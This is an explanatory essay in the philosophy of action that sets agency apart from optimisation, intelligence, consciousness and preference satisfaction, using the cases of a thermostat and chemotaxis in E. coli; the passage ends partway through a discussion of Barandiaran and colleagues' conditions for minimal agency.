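# Agency and how it differs from optimisation, intelligence, consciousness and preference satisfaction

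## What an account of agency has to explain

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is a being or system that has this capacity. A person signing a letter is an agent, and so, on many views, is a cat stalking a bird, but a stone rolling down a hill is not. Philosophers of action try to explain this difference, and simple definitions tend to count too many things as agents. Ferrero points out in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022) that if agency were just the power to make things happen, the sun would be an agent when it burns someone's skin, as would vinegar when it curdles milk.

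A woman raises her arm to hail a taxi. That night someone tickles her in her sleep, and the same arm goes up. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains if one subtracts the arm's going up from the raising of the arm. According to Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum's *Action*, philosophers most often put the central question of the philosophy of action in his terms. They commonly take him to be looking for an extra factor that is present when she hails the taxi and missing when she sleeps. Some contest this reading because they doubt that an action is a movement plus an extra factor.

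The difference affects how we should respond. In Ferrero's example, it would be a mistake to dodge a dog that is chasing you as if it were a flying ball. If the pursuer is human, we can also demand a reason and blame him if he has none.

People often use optimisation, intelligence, consciousness, preference satisfaction or behavioural complexity as a proxy for agency. Someone who calls a system an agent because it is clever, or because it reliably reaches some outcome, has in effect proposed an answer to Wittgenstein's question. It helps to know the answer that most philosophers of action have worked with, and the problem it ran into.

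### The standard conception and the standard theory

That answer goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and to the papers Donald Davidson published from 1963 on. Although they disagreed about a good deal, they shared what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard conception of action. On this conception, intentional action is the basic notion and action in general derives from it, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason.

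The first claim needs some care, because people do many things they don't intend to do. A householder flicks a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Anscombe and Davidson treat this as one event with several descriptions. If we describe it as turning on the light, the householder did it intentionally, but if we describe it as alerting the burglar, he did not. On their view, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description, so alerting the burglar is something the householder did. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of Oedipus, who intentionally strikes a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally strikes his father.

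For Anscombe, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. Her example is a man moving his arm up and down at a pump. Asked why, he says he is working the pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is pumping water into the house. Asked why again, he says the water is poisoned and he means to kill the people inside. Each answer is a further description of what he is doing. If at some step he sincerely replies that he didn't know he was doing that, then he was not acting intentionally under that description. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, finds this approach strikingly social, which is understandable because it identifies intentional action by a question that one person can ask another.

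Davidson thought that a reason must also be a cause. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum illustrate his argument with a man named Larry who goes to the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes the barber has some. Either pair of desire and belief would make sense of the trip, but suppose he went for the haircut. What makes the haircut the reason he acted on, and the soda only a reason he had? Davidson's answer was that the first pair caused him to go and the second did not. Out of this grew the standard theory, which philosophers also call the causal theory of action:

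*A movement is an intentional action if and only if the right mental states cause it in the right way.*

The right states are those that make the movement reasonable from the agent's own point of view. In 1963, Davidson took them to be a desire and a belief. Most later defenders add an intention, which Michael Bratman argued plays a role that desires cannot. Someone may want clean teeth and believe that she must go to a dentist to get them, but still not set off until she intends to go. On this theory, an agent is a being in which states like these would cause the movements they make reasonable.

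Some philosophers reject the causal theory and hold that the agent herself causes the action, rather than any state or event in her. Others explain an action by its goal and deny that this explanation is causal. The causal view is the most widely accepted, mainly because it treats agency as part of the ordinary natural order. But Audi warns in *Wittgenstein's Subtraction Question* that the most obvious causal answer, that an intention caused the arm to rise, is too simple. The difficulty lies in the last four words of the formula above.

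### The climber

Davidson himself described the case that has been a problem for the theory ever since. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be free of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would be enough. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens.

The climber has a desire and a belief that would make sense of letting go, and they cause his hands to open. Yet he did not let go in the way the woman raised her arm. What happened to him is closer to a fit of trembling. Adding an intention does not help. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the climber already intends to loosen his grip, and this intention unnerves him.

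Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In the climber's case the chain goes wrong between the mind and the movement, but it can also go wrong between the movement and its result. A nephew who means to kill his uncle for the inheritance is driving to the uncle's house when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew is acting, since he is driving, and he brings about the death he wanted, but he does not kill his uncle intentionally. A fairly natural way to handle this case is to require that events follow the agent's plan. The climber's case is harder because he performs no action to which one could add such a condition.

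Philosophers have proposed several ways to handle Davidson's climber case. Alfred Mele has proposed that the intention must be the proximate cause of the movement, which leaves no room for an attack of nerves in between. Others require the movement to stay sensitive to circumstances. A man who lets go on purpose would open his hands differently if the rope were sticky, and might change his mind if he noticed that a latch fastened it to his hips, whereas the unnerved climber's hands would just go slack. Harry Frankfurt focused on what happens during a movement rather than what comes before it, and held that the agent has to be guiding it. None of these proposals has won general agreement. Davidson was pessimistic about all such attempts and suggested that the causal theory gives only necessary conditions for agency.

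Guidance looks like the most promising of the repairs, since the climber plainly lacks control over his hands. But it solves only part of the problem. Many mechanisms correct their output as conditions change, including some inside the climber's own body, so we still have to explain when the climber himself is doing the correcting. Some critics take deviance to be a symptom of a deeper fault. They object that in a sequence of states that cause other states, nobody does anything.

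### Three kinds of agency

The climber example suggests that the simple causal formula is too broad. The theory also seems too narrow, because it explains agency by beliefs, desires and intentions, and some simple organisms seem to act without having any. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) traces this problem to philosophers taking human intentional action as their model, which makes it difficult to say anything positive about more elementary forms of agency. It is better to distinguish three kinds of agency from the start.

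Minimal agency is the simplest kind of agency yet proposed. A minimal agent regulates its interactions with its environment according to a goal or norm, and needs no beliefs or intentions to do so. Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) require the agent to be a unified thing, distinct from its environment, that does something by itself. They also require it to maintain itself through its metabolism, which includes bacteria but excludes machines.

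The standard theory describes intentional agency, the capacity to act for reasons. The poisoner at the pump has this capacity, and so does someone who reaches for her phone at dinner to check for a message.

Suppose, though, that she has resolved to stop doing this and wishes the urge would go away. She still checks the phone intentionally, but she falls short of self-governance, which is acting on motives that one endorses and that are in some sense one's own. Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents because they have desires about which of their desires move them. Bratman appeals instead to long-standing policies about which desires to treat as reasons. He argues that these policies help to unify a person's life over time and so have the authority to represent her point of view.

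The more complex kinds of agency may not simply add capacities to the simpler ones. Ferrero leaves open whether a rational agent's capacities add to those of a simpler agent or transform them. To test claims about agency, it is enough that the kinds differ. The claim that agents must be conscious, for example, might be true of self-governance and false of minimal agency, so people who debate it without specifying which kind they mean can easily keep repeating the same arguments.

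### Five candidate properties

Optimisation is a process that reliably moves a system towards a small set of target states, or towards higher values of some measure. Action follows a similar pattern. A woman crossing the street heads for the far side, steps round a puddle and stops when she gets there. Ferrero thinks that some kind of purposiveness is necessary for agency, but he notes that a physical system settling into equilibrium may seem to persist in the same way, and we might not want to credit it with a purpose. He leaves open whether the outward pattern is enough to tell the two apart or whether a real pursuer of goals must represent its goal internally.

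Intelligence is the ability to solve problems or reach goals across many situations. An agent who acts for reasons needs some intelligence to connect ends with means, and the kind of planning Bratman describes, such as booking a hotel now for a holiday months away, takes a fair amount. This makes it easy to infer, mistakenly, that anything intelligent is an agent.

A conscious being has subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be that being. Acting usually comes with a sense of doing something, and Anscombe held that people know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. It is therefore natural to suppose that acting requires experience. Davidson, however, held that a cook can add spice to a stew to improve it without having his reasons in mind, as long as he would have reasoned from them had he been aware of them. Few philosophers would accept that all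 our actions might be like this. The cook also still has experiences, such as tasting the stew, so the example leaves open whether a being with no experience at all could act.

A person's preference is satisfied when the world becomes as they prefer it to be, whoever or whatever causes the change. This can happen without the person intentionally bringing it about, as when the nephew on the road accidentally killed the uncle he wanted to kill. Preference satisfaction is easy to confuse with agency because desire is half of Davidson's original account, and a successful action normally gets the agent something she wanted.

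Behavioural complexity is how varied, long and finely ordered a system's outward behaviour is, whatever produces it. It is appealing because observers can see behaviour. Daniel Dennett has defended a related view, that it is appropriate to ascribe mental states, and agency along with them, whenever doing so yields successful predictions. Predictive success is not the same as complexity, but ascribing beliefs and goals tends to be useful when behaviour is long and orderly. Most defenders of the standard theory also require that the system really has internal states with the right content.

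### How a case tests a claim

If one of these properties amounts to agency, it must be both sufficient for agency (everything that has it is an agent) and necessary (every agent has it). The climber counts against the claim that desire, belief and a matching movement are sufficient. A creature that acts without representing anything would count against the claim that beliefs and intentions are necessary.

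A counterexample refutes a theory only for those who accept the verdict on the case, and the theory's defenders often reject it. David Velleman argued that a person can disown the desires that cause her behaviour, as the woman with the phone does, and concluded that the standard theory leaves the agent out. Mele replied that the agent in such cases does take part, but defectively. Defenders can also accept the verdict and narrow the claim. If the counterexample is a simple organism, they can say that the standard theory was only ever an account of intentional agency, and that other kinds may exist. Both responses are legitimate, but a defender who narrows the claim gives up on saying what agency as such is, and one who rejects the verdict needs a reason other than saving the theory.

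The verdicts come largely from intuition, and people see agency very readily. *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944) describes a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. In the first experiment, 34 undergraduate women watched the film twice, with no instruction except to "write down what happened in the picture". All but one described the actions of living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story, commonly about two men fighting over a girl. In the second, 36 viewers were told to treat the shapes as persons, and 35 of them called the large triangle aggressive, a bully or something similar. The first experiment is stronger evidence because nobody had suggested to those viewers that the shapes were persons.

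It is still weaker evidence than it may look. The women were writing descriptions, and nobody asked them whether cardboard can want anything. Heider and Simmel themselves used a few "anthropomorphic" words to list the scenes, because a purely geometrical account would have been too complicated to follow. The result does support the claim that a pattern of movement alone can prompt talk of agents, before the viewer has thought about what produces the movement. A judgement about whether something is an agent therefore deserves more trust if it survives learning how the thing works. Even the one viewer who kept to geometry, and seemed to be resisting the habit, ended her report by calling the large triangle "he".

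## A thermostat: does optimisation make an agent?

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature by switching a heater on and off. Many simple thermostats sense the temperature with a strip of two metals, such as steel and copper, which expand at different rates, so the strip curves as it warms or cools. According to EBSCO's reference entry, a given amount of curvature can trigger the heating.

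Suppose that a thermostat has a set point of 20 °C and switches the heater on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C. It is 5 °C outside. The room loses 1.5 degrees an hour with the heater off and gains 3 degrees an hour with it on, so the heater alternates between 20 minutes on and 40 minutes off. Then someone opens a window a little, which doubles the heat loss. The heater now takes 40 minutes to warm the room by a degree, and the room takes 20 minutes to cool again. The heater runs twice as much as before, and the room stays within the same one-degree band. If someone opens the window wide, so that heat escapes four times as fast as at first, the heater runs continuously and the room settles at about 16 °C.

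The thermostat has no information about the window. It responds only to its own temperature, and it would do the same on a colder night. Within limits, it still brings the room back to a small set of states after a disturbance. That is optimisation, so if optimisation is sufficient for agency, the thermostat is an agent. The weakest version of this claim is that the thermostat has minimal agency.

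### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) then used this idea to classify the behaviour of animals and machines. The paper calls behaviour purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to some final condition, and teleological if the remaining distance from that condition controls what the object does next. A clock's behaviour is orderly but not purposeful, because it has no final condition to reach, while a target-seeking torpedo's is teleological because the torpedo uses its error to correct its course.

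"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" never mentions thermostats, but the loop above fits its description. A thermostat is like the paper's amoeba, which follows a source without anticipating where the source will go, rather than its cat, which runs to where the mouse is about to be. However, the paper counts only active behaviour as purposeful, and behaviour is active only if the object itself supplies the energy. A thermostat only switches a heater, so by this definition the two together seem to have a purpose, but not the thermostat alone.

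Feedback is also too common to be what makes something an agent. It keeps a sleeper's temperature steady while she does nothing. Rosenblueth and his co-authors wanted to restore purpose as a scientific concept, and their definition does that reasonably well, but it does not explain when a purpose belongs to an agent.

### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as it was designed to, as we do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. For example, we predict that a thermostat will turn off the boiler once it believes that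 the room is warm enough. Dennett argues that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively really has beliefs and desires, because being predictable in this way is all it takes to have them.

Dennett himself raises the obvious objection that the strategy works on everything, using the lectern he is speaking from as an example. If we suppose that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we should predict that it will stay put, and it does. He replies that this gives us no predictive power we lacked before, since we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and made up the beliefs to fit.

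An engineer who understands a thermostat's wiring doesn't need to ascribe beliefs to it, and Martians with perfect physics might not need to ascribe them to us. Dennett answers that these Martians would still miss a pattern. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares, but they might not see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anyone describes it. Dennett says we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective matter.

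Dennett calls the thermostat about the most degenerate case worth our attention. It has no concept of heat, and an engineer could connect the same control unit to a water tank or a train, where it would regulate volume or speed. If we gave it a way to see occupants shivering, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel, it could do fewer other jobs unchanged. The more we add, the more reason we have to say that its states are about the room it heats. He finds "no magic moment" on the way from the thermostat to us.

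Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks this is too generous. He accepts most of Dennett's picture but adds a "unity condition", which lets us speak of wants and beliefs only where doing so unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. An animal may seek food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and getting food may be all that these episodes share. But if an animal simply waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, we can describe everything it does without mentioning a desire for food. The thermostat is like this second animal, because one kind of input always produces one kind of output.

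Dennett could answer that the ascription unites different thermostats, since a digital one may share no parts with a bimetallic one. But the design stance unites them just as well, as devices for holding a temperature. Bennett's condition therefore seems to exclude the thermostat for a good reason. It also allows for degrees, since a goal can unify behaviour to a greater or lesser extent, and some things don't qualify at all.

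### Four formal definitions

Several researchers have tried to make these ideas precise enough to calculate with. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting a system's outputs. A device description specifies the output for each input. An agent description specifies a goal and assumes that the system usually picks the best action for it. Let *D* be the probability that the device descriptions, weighted and added together, give to the behaviour we observe, and let *A* be the same for the agent descriptions. If we start with no preference between the two, Bayes' rule gives:

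*P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)*

A falling stone should score low. Someone who says that it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws predict the path directly. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo should score high, even though it only reacts to the board, because its mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers and "it wants to win" is short. The thermostat is a borderline case. "Start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. If they also predict its behaviour equally well, the probability that it is an agent is one half.

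*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) uses a consistency check instead of comparing predictions. We assign a goal to the system and a belief to each of its internal states, where a belief is a set of probabilities about the world outside the system. We then check whether the states change as those beliefs should, and whether the system's outputs are the best ones given its beliefs and goal. A system that only updates beliefs counts as a reasoner but not yet as an agent.

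*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system without referring to beliefs. Such a system tends to evolve from a wide range of starting configurations towards a much smaller target set, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A ball in a valley qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom from wherever we put it. So does a tree, which keeps growing after we cut off a branch. Colliding billiard balls don't qualify, because nudging one changes where they all end up.

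The room, heater and thermostat together easily qualify as an optimising system. The starting range includes any ordinary indoor temperature, the target is the band around 20 °C, and a slightly open window is a disturbance from which the system recovers. But a room with no heater also qualifies, if we include the air outside, because it drifts to 5 °C from any starting temperature. The thermostat lets us change the target. After a small turn of the dial, the system heads just as reliably for 22 °C, whereas no small change to a ball in a valley will make it roll to the top. Flint calls this property retargetability and suggests that it may point to something like the concept of an agent. In his view, a tree is an optimising system but not an agent.

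*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that an agent acts because of what its action will bring about. It proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing outputs, if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow very well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it if the firm learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

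"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Choosing right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the way it chose with probability only 0.25, the two chances of getting the cheese swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left. The experimenter can also test what the mouse wants by making its position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. The mouse will then stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it valued its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

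If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat still switches it on at 19.5 °C. The room gets colder, so the switch stays on. With the numbers above, and cooling as powerful as the heating was, the room falls below 14 °C within an hour. The thermostat does not adapt, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent.

They qualify this verdict by counting the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because the designers would probably have designed it differently had they known that the heater would cool. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished program, because its policy no longer changes. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

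We may learn nothing about the thermostat from this, because the engineers do all the adapting. If a plumber cuts a rock to fit a pipe, the rock and the plumber together would also have adapted to a wider pipe, but we learn nothing about the rock. Testing the device alone is more informative, though the test may be easier to pass than it looks. An engineer could add a circuit that reverses the switch whenever the room's temperature moves the wrong way for ten minutes. The thermostat would then cope with the rewired heater, but it would be odd if a few extra parts had made it an agent. It would still fail if someone changed its environment in a way the circuit didn't cover. Adaptation of this kind comes in degrees, and the definition leaves open how much an agent needs.

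Kenton and colleagues object that Flint does not say which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment. Retargetability doesn't obviously help, because changing almost any variable changes the outcome. In our room, putting a candle under the metal strip would change the final temperature, just as turning the dial would. Flint would probably reject the demand, which he compares to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. That is a fair defence of a theory of optimisation, but anyone who wants a theory of agency still has to identify the agent.

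They have two objections to Orseau and colleagues' method. First, when a system has only a few possible behaviours, its description is already so short that mentioning a goal cannot shorten it further, and a thermostat that can only switch on or off comes close to this. Second, the method is based only on what a system actually does, so it may classify an accidentally optimal system, like the rock in the pipe, as an agent. The second objection seems decisive against any test that relies on observation alone, because a thermostat and a system that really aimed at warmth could behave identically for years and differ only after someone rewired the heater.

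### A bottle cap and natural selection

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan argues against defining a system as optimising something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or doing something random. By this definition, a bottle cap optimises the amount of water in the bottle, because much of the water would probably evaporate or spill without it. But the cap is just a rigid object that some optimiser designed to keep water in. The definition also wrongly implies that Filan's liver, a more complicated system, optimises his bank balance, because he would earn nothing without it.

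The definition also misses some cases of optimisation. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go well while the master Shin Jinseo stands unnoticed behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Filan is trying to win, even though removing him would make his side more likely to win.

Flint's definition correctly rules out the bottle cap as an optimiser. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the starting set, and if a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. The thermostat does bring the room back to its set temperature. This difference separates optimisers from things that merely hold a state in place, but we still have to separate agents from other optimisers.

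The gap between optimisation and agency is much wider in natural selection. It has produced eyes, wings and immune systems, and Filan describes evolution as "sort of an optimisation process". If optimisation were sufficient for agency, natural selection would be a very powerful agent, but it's hard to find anything there that acts. Hares live, breed and die, and natural selection is the fact that hares with some inherited traits leave more offspring than hares with others.

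It isn't obvious what the goal of natural selection would be. The usual candidate is reproductive success, but in the comments on Flint's essay, Aryeh Englander reports a colleague's suggestion that the target is any arrangement in which the kinds and numbers of living things stay roughly stable. On that reading, natural selection didn't optimise for intelligence but reached a stable arrangement that happened to include it.

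The test in *Discovering Agents* does not clearly exclude natural selection. If winters lose their snow, white coats will expose hares instead of hiding them, and brown coats will spread over many generations. The coats change because their effects have changed, much as a program's policy changes in training. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent. Someone could accept that natural selection is also an agent, in a very thin sense of the word. Bennett agrees with Dennett that evolution resembles an individual's thinking closely enough for talk of Mother Nature's plans to make sense.

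But the resemblance is limited. A planner can accept a loss now for a gain later, while natural selection tends to eliminate a harmful trait even if it would have been useful a thousand generations later. Natural selection also isn't a unified thing distinct from its environment, which Barandiaran and colleagues require of even a minimal agent. Their requirement seems reasonable, because without such a thing there is a process that produces results but no one who brings them about.

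Some writers avoid these cases by defining optimisation more narrowly. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* quotes a 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues, on which an optimiser searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The thermostat doesn't search, so it is not an optimiser on this definition. This brings optimisation closer to agency, but only because the definition already includes part of what we wanted to explain.

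### Does the answer depend on a frame of reference?

The thermostat has passed some tests for agency and failed others, and some results depended on what we counted as part of it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that we should expect this. It takes four conditions for agency, largely from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues that deciding whether a system meets any of these conditions requires a further choice, which it calls arbitrary. Together, these choices make up a reference frame.

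We can draw the boundary around the thermostat in several ways. Whether it is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we include in our model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. We can describe even a broken thermostat, whose output always sets the room to 20 °C, as having the goal of doing so. Mathematically, if we try to infer a system's goal from its behaviour, the hypothesis that every outcome is worth nothing to it always fits, since every action is then equally good. The last condition is also ambiguous, because a thermostat can be seen as adapting if we look at its output, which changes with the temperature, but not if we look at its rule, which never changes.

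The argument from boundaries proves little by itself. A thermostat's weight depends on whether we include its casing, but once we have decided what to include, the weight isn't up to us. Abel and colleagues anticipate a reply like this and say that their case does not depend on boundaries alone.

The argument about adaptation has the same weakness. A thermostat's output varies with its input, but the rule it follows doesn't vary with experience. Which of these two properties we call "adaptation" is a choice about how to use the word.

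The choice of variables is a bigger problem. If we leave out a decision that affects the system, the method in *Discovering Agents* will label its effects as decisions. A realist can call that a mistake caused by an incomplete model. But Kenton and colleagues also describe a learning program in which one part, the critic, predicts rewards and another, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed model of the program contains two agents and a coarser one contains only one, yet they consider both models accurate. So it seems that at least the number of agents can depend on how finely we describe a system.

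Abel and colleagues' case is strongest for goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) likewise finds that there is usually more than one reasonable way to treat a system as if it were an agent. But some of the alternatives are much worse than others. If we open the window, a working thermostat runs the heater for 40 minutes an hour instead of 20, while a stuck one does not change how long the heater runs. This difference exists in every frame. Abel and colleagues note that behaviour does not determine a system's goal when nobody intervenes, but opening the window is an intervention.

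Dennett had already conceded that interests affect which beliefs we ascribe, and that two rival interpretations might work equally well. He denied that this made the matter subjective, because it is an objective fact which interpretations work and how well. Filan goes further and calls agency "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". He objects to defining an optimiser as something whose behaviour we can't usefully predict mechanically, because anyone could then stop a program from being an optimiser just by working through its source code.

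Abel and colleagues could accept Dennett's facts and still ask why predictive success should decide whether something is an agent. They mention it as one possible principle for choosing a frame, but say it is unclear which principles are defensible. The question is reasonable, but it supports a weaker conclusion than theirs, because having to choose a standard doesn't make the choice arbitrary. Nobody has a reason to use a frame on which a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, whereas some sensible standards count a thermostat as an agent and others don't. Frame-dependence therefore matters most in borderline cases such as the thermostat.

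The thermostat's goal is also unusually easy to dispute because nothing in the device favours 20 °C over 15 °C. A person chose the number, and the thermostat will last just as long in a cold room. Barandiaran and colleagues think a real agent's goals come from its need to keep itself going. If so, a system's goal could be a fact about the system that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of frame.

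## A bacterium swimming towards food: adaptation without understanding

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and has no nervous system, but it reliably gathers where there is sugar. Unlike a thermostat, it has something at stake, because it eventually dies without food, and nobody gave it the goal of finding food. Biologists know in unusual detail how it does this, so we can check claims about its goals against the mechanism.

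### Runs, tumbles and memory

*E. coli* swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. When they turn counter-clockwise, the bacterium moves in a roughly straight line, which biologists call a run. A brief clockwise turn makes it tumble and point in a more or less random direction. The bacterium can change how long it runs before it tumbles, but it cannot steer towards anything.

Lecuit's *Cellular Motility* collects several classic experiments on this behaviour. In 1972, Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked 35 normal bacteria in a uniform liquid, using a microscope that automatically follows one swimming cell at a time. Runs lasted 0.86 seconds on average and tumbles 0.14 seconds. At the average speed of 14 micrometres per second, a typical run covers about 12 micrometres, or six body lengths. In a gradient of serine or aspartate, two amino acids that attract *E. coli*, the bacteria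 tumbled less often while swimming up the gradient, but while swimming down it they tumbled as often as they did with no gradient.

This is enough to get them to the food. Suppose, for simplicity, that a bacterium can only swim straight up or straight down a gradient, and that its upward runs last 1.2 seconds while its downward runs still last 0.86 seconds. An upward run then covers 17 micrometres and a downward run 12. Two such runs and their tumbles take 2.3 seconds and move the bacterium 5 micrometres up the gradient, or about one body length per second, although it picks every direction at random.

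To prolong the right runs, the bacterium has to detect that the concentration is rising. It is too small to do this by comparing the concentrations at its front and back. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland calculated in 1972 that, in one gradient that bacteria can climb, these differ by only one part in 10,000. At a low concentration, there might be 60 molecules near each end, give or take 8, so random variation would be far larger than the difference.

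Macnab and Koshland therefore tested whether bacteria compare concentrations over time. They took about 0.2 seconds to mix *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli*, into a liquid with a different but uniform concentration of serine. The liquid had no spatial gradient, but the bacteria behaved as if it did. After a sudden rise in serine, they swam unusually smoothly and in some cases took as long as five minutes to return to normal. After a sudden fall, they tumbled constantly and recovered within 12 seconds. These changes were much larger than a bacterium would meet in a single run. Because *E. coli*'s runs last about a second, it can only usefully compare concentrations over seconds rather than minutes.

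The memory consists of a fast reaction and a slow one. When an attractant binds to receptors on the cell's surface, it quickly weakens an internal signal for tumbling, and the run continues. A slower reaction then attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, which restores the signal even if the attractant is still there. The tags lag behind the concentration, so they reflect what it was a few seconds ago. While the concentration keeps rising, the tags never catch up and the runs stay long.

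### Swimming towards useless sugar

In the 1960s, many biologists believed that bacteria sensed the energy they got from food. Julius Adler tested this in 1969 by putting a thin tube of a chemical into a suspension of *E. coli*, waiting an hour and counting the bacteria inside the tube. Mutants that lacked the three enzymes *E. coli* needs to break down the sugar galactose still swam into it in large numbers. Normal bacteria ignored glycerol, although they can live on it. They swarmed towards serine but not towards pyruvate, which they make from serine and readily break down. Adler concluded that bacteria detect the attractants themselves, and that metabolising a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for attraction to it.

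Understanding what one is doing means representing what the action brings about and why it matters, so that one's behaviour changes when either changes. Adler's mutants swam towards galactose even though reaching it no longer mattered for them. This is easy to explain without assuming that the mutants understood what they were doing. Their ancestors could use galactose, so those that swam towards it tended to do better, and the mutants inherited their receptors.

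Responding to something useless doesn't by itself prove a lack of understanding, since people drink diet cola, which has almost no calories. But someone who needs energy and learns this can switch to juice, whereas the pathway Adler studied carries no signal to the flagella about what the sugar does inside the cell.

In some bacteria, swimming depends more on whether they can metabolise a chemical. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, review the evidence on *Azospirillum brasilense*, a soil bacterium. Chemicals that resemble its food do not attract it if it cannot metabolise them. If experimenters block the metabolism of one attractant, the bacterium stops swimming towards it but still swims towards the others.

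This is still not understanding, because the bacterium can respond to the benefit only once it has begun to receive it. Egbert and colleagues simulated bacteria that each contain a simple self-sustaining reaction. The more product the reaction makes, the more the bacterium tumbles, so it stays put where its metabolism is doing well and moves on where it is doing badly. It finds food without having receptors or comparing past and present concentrations. The simulation shows that behaviour can depend on the value of food without anything representing that value in advance, though it doesn't show that real bacteria work this way.

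### Three conditions for minimal agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) argues that an organism this simple can still be an agent. It proposes three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for minimal agency.

The individuality condition requires the system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because it suits us to group them. A cell doesn't depend on us in this way, because its reactions build its membrane and the membrane keeps the reactions together. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an agent's boundary depended on an observer, we would have to ask what makes the observer an individual, and so on without end. This argument shows that some individuals must define themselves, but not that every agent must.

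The second condition, which they call interactional asymmetry, is that the agent has to be the source of what it does, but it is hard to say what this means. Requiring the agent to supply the energy, as Rosenblueth and his co-authors did for active behaviour, would seem to exclude a gliding bird, which is still acting when it lets the wind carry it and spends very little energy on small movements of its wings. A statistical measure of whether the agent influences the environment more than the environment influences it might barely distinguish someone diving off a cliff from someone falling off it, because gravity dominates both descents and the two people move in almost the same way after the first split second.

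Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker requirement, that the agent modulates its interaction with the environment. They express this in three equations:

*dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)*

*dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)*

*Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q*

*S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike. The third adds the asymmetry by having the agent's own state change one or more of those conditions, *p*, for some interval *T*. The diver pushes off and then falls under gravity, the bird tilts a wing, and the bacterium reverses its flagella. The paper acknowledges that the modeller can often choose what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable, so Abel and colleagues' worry about frames of reference applies here too.

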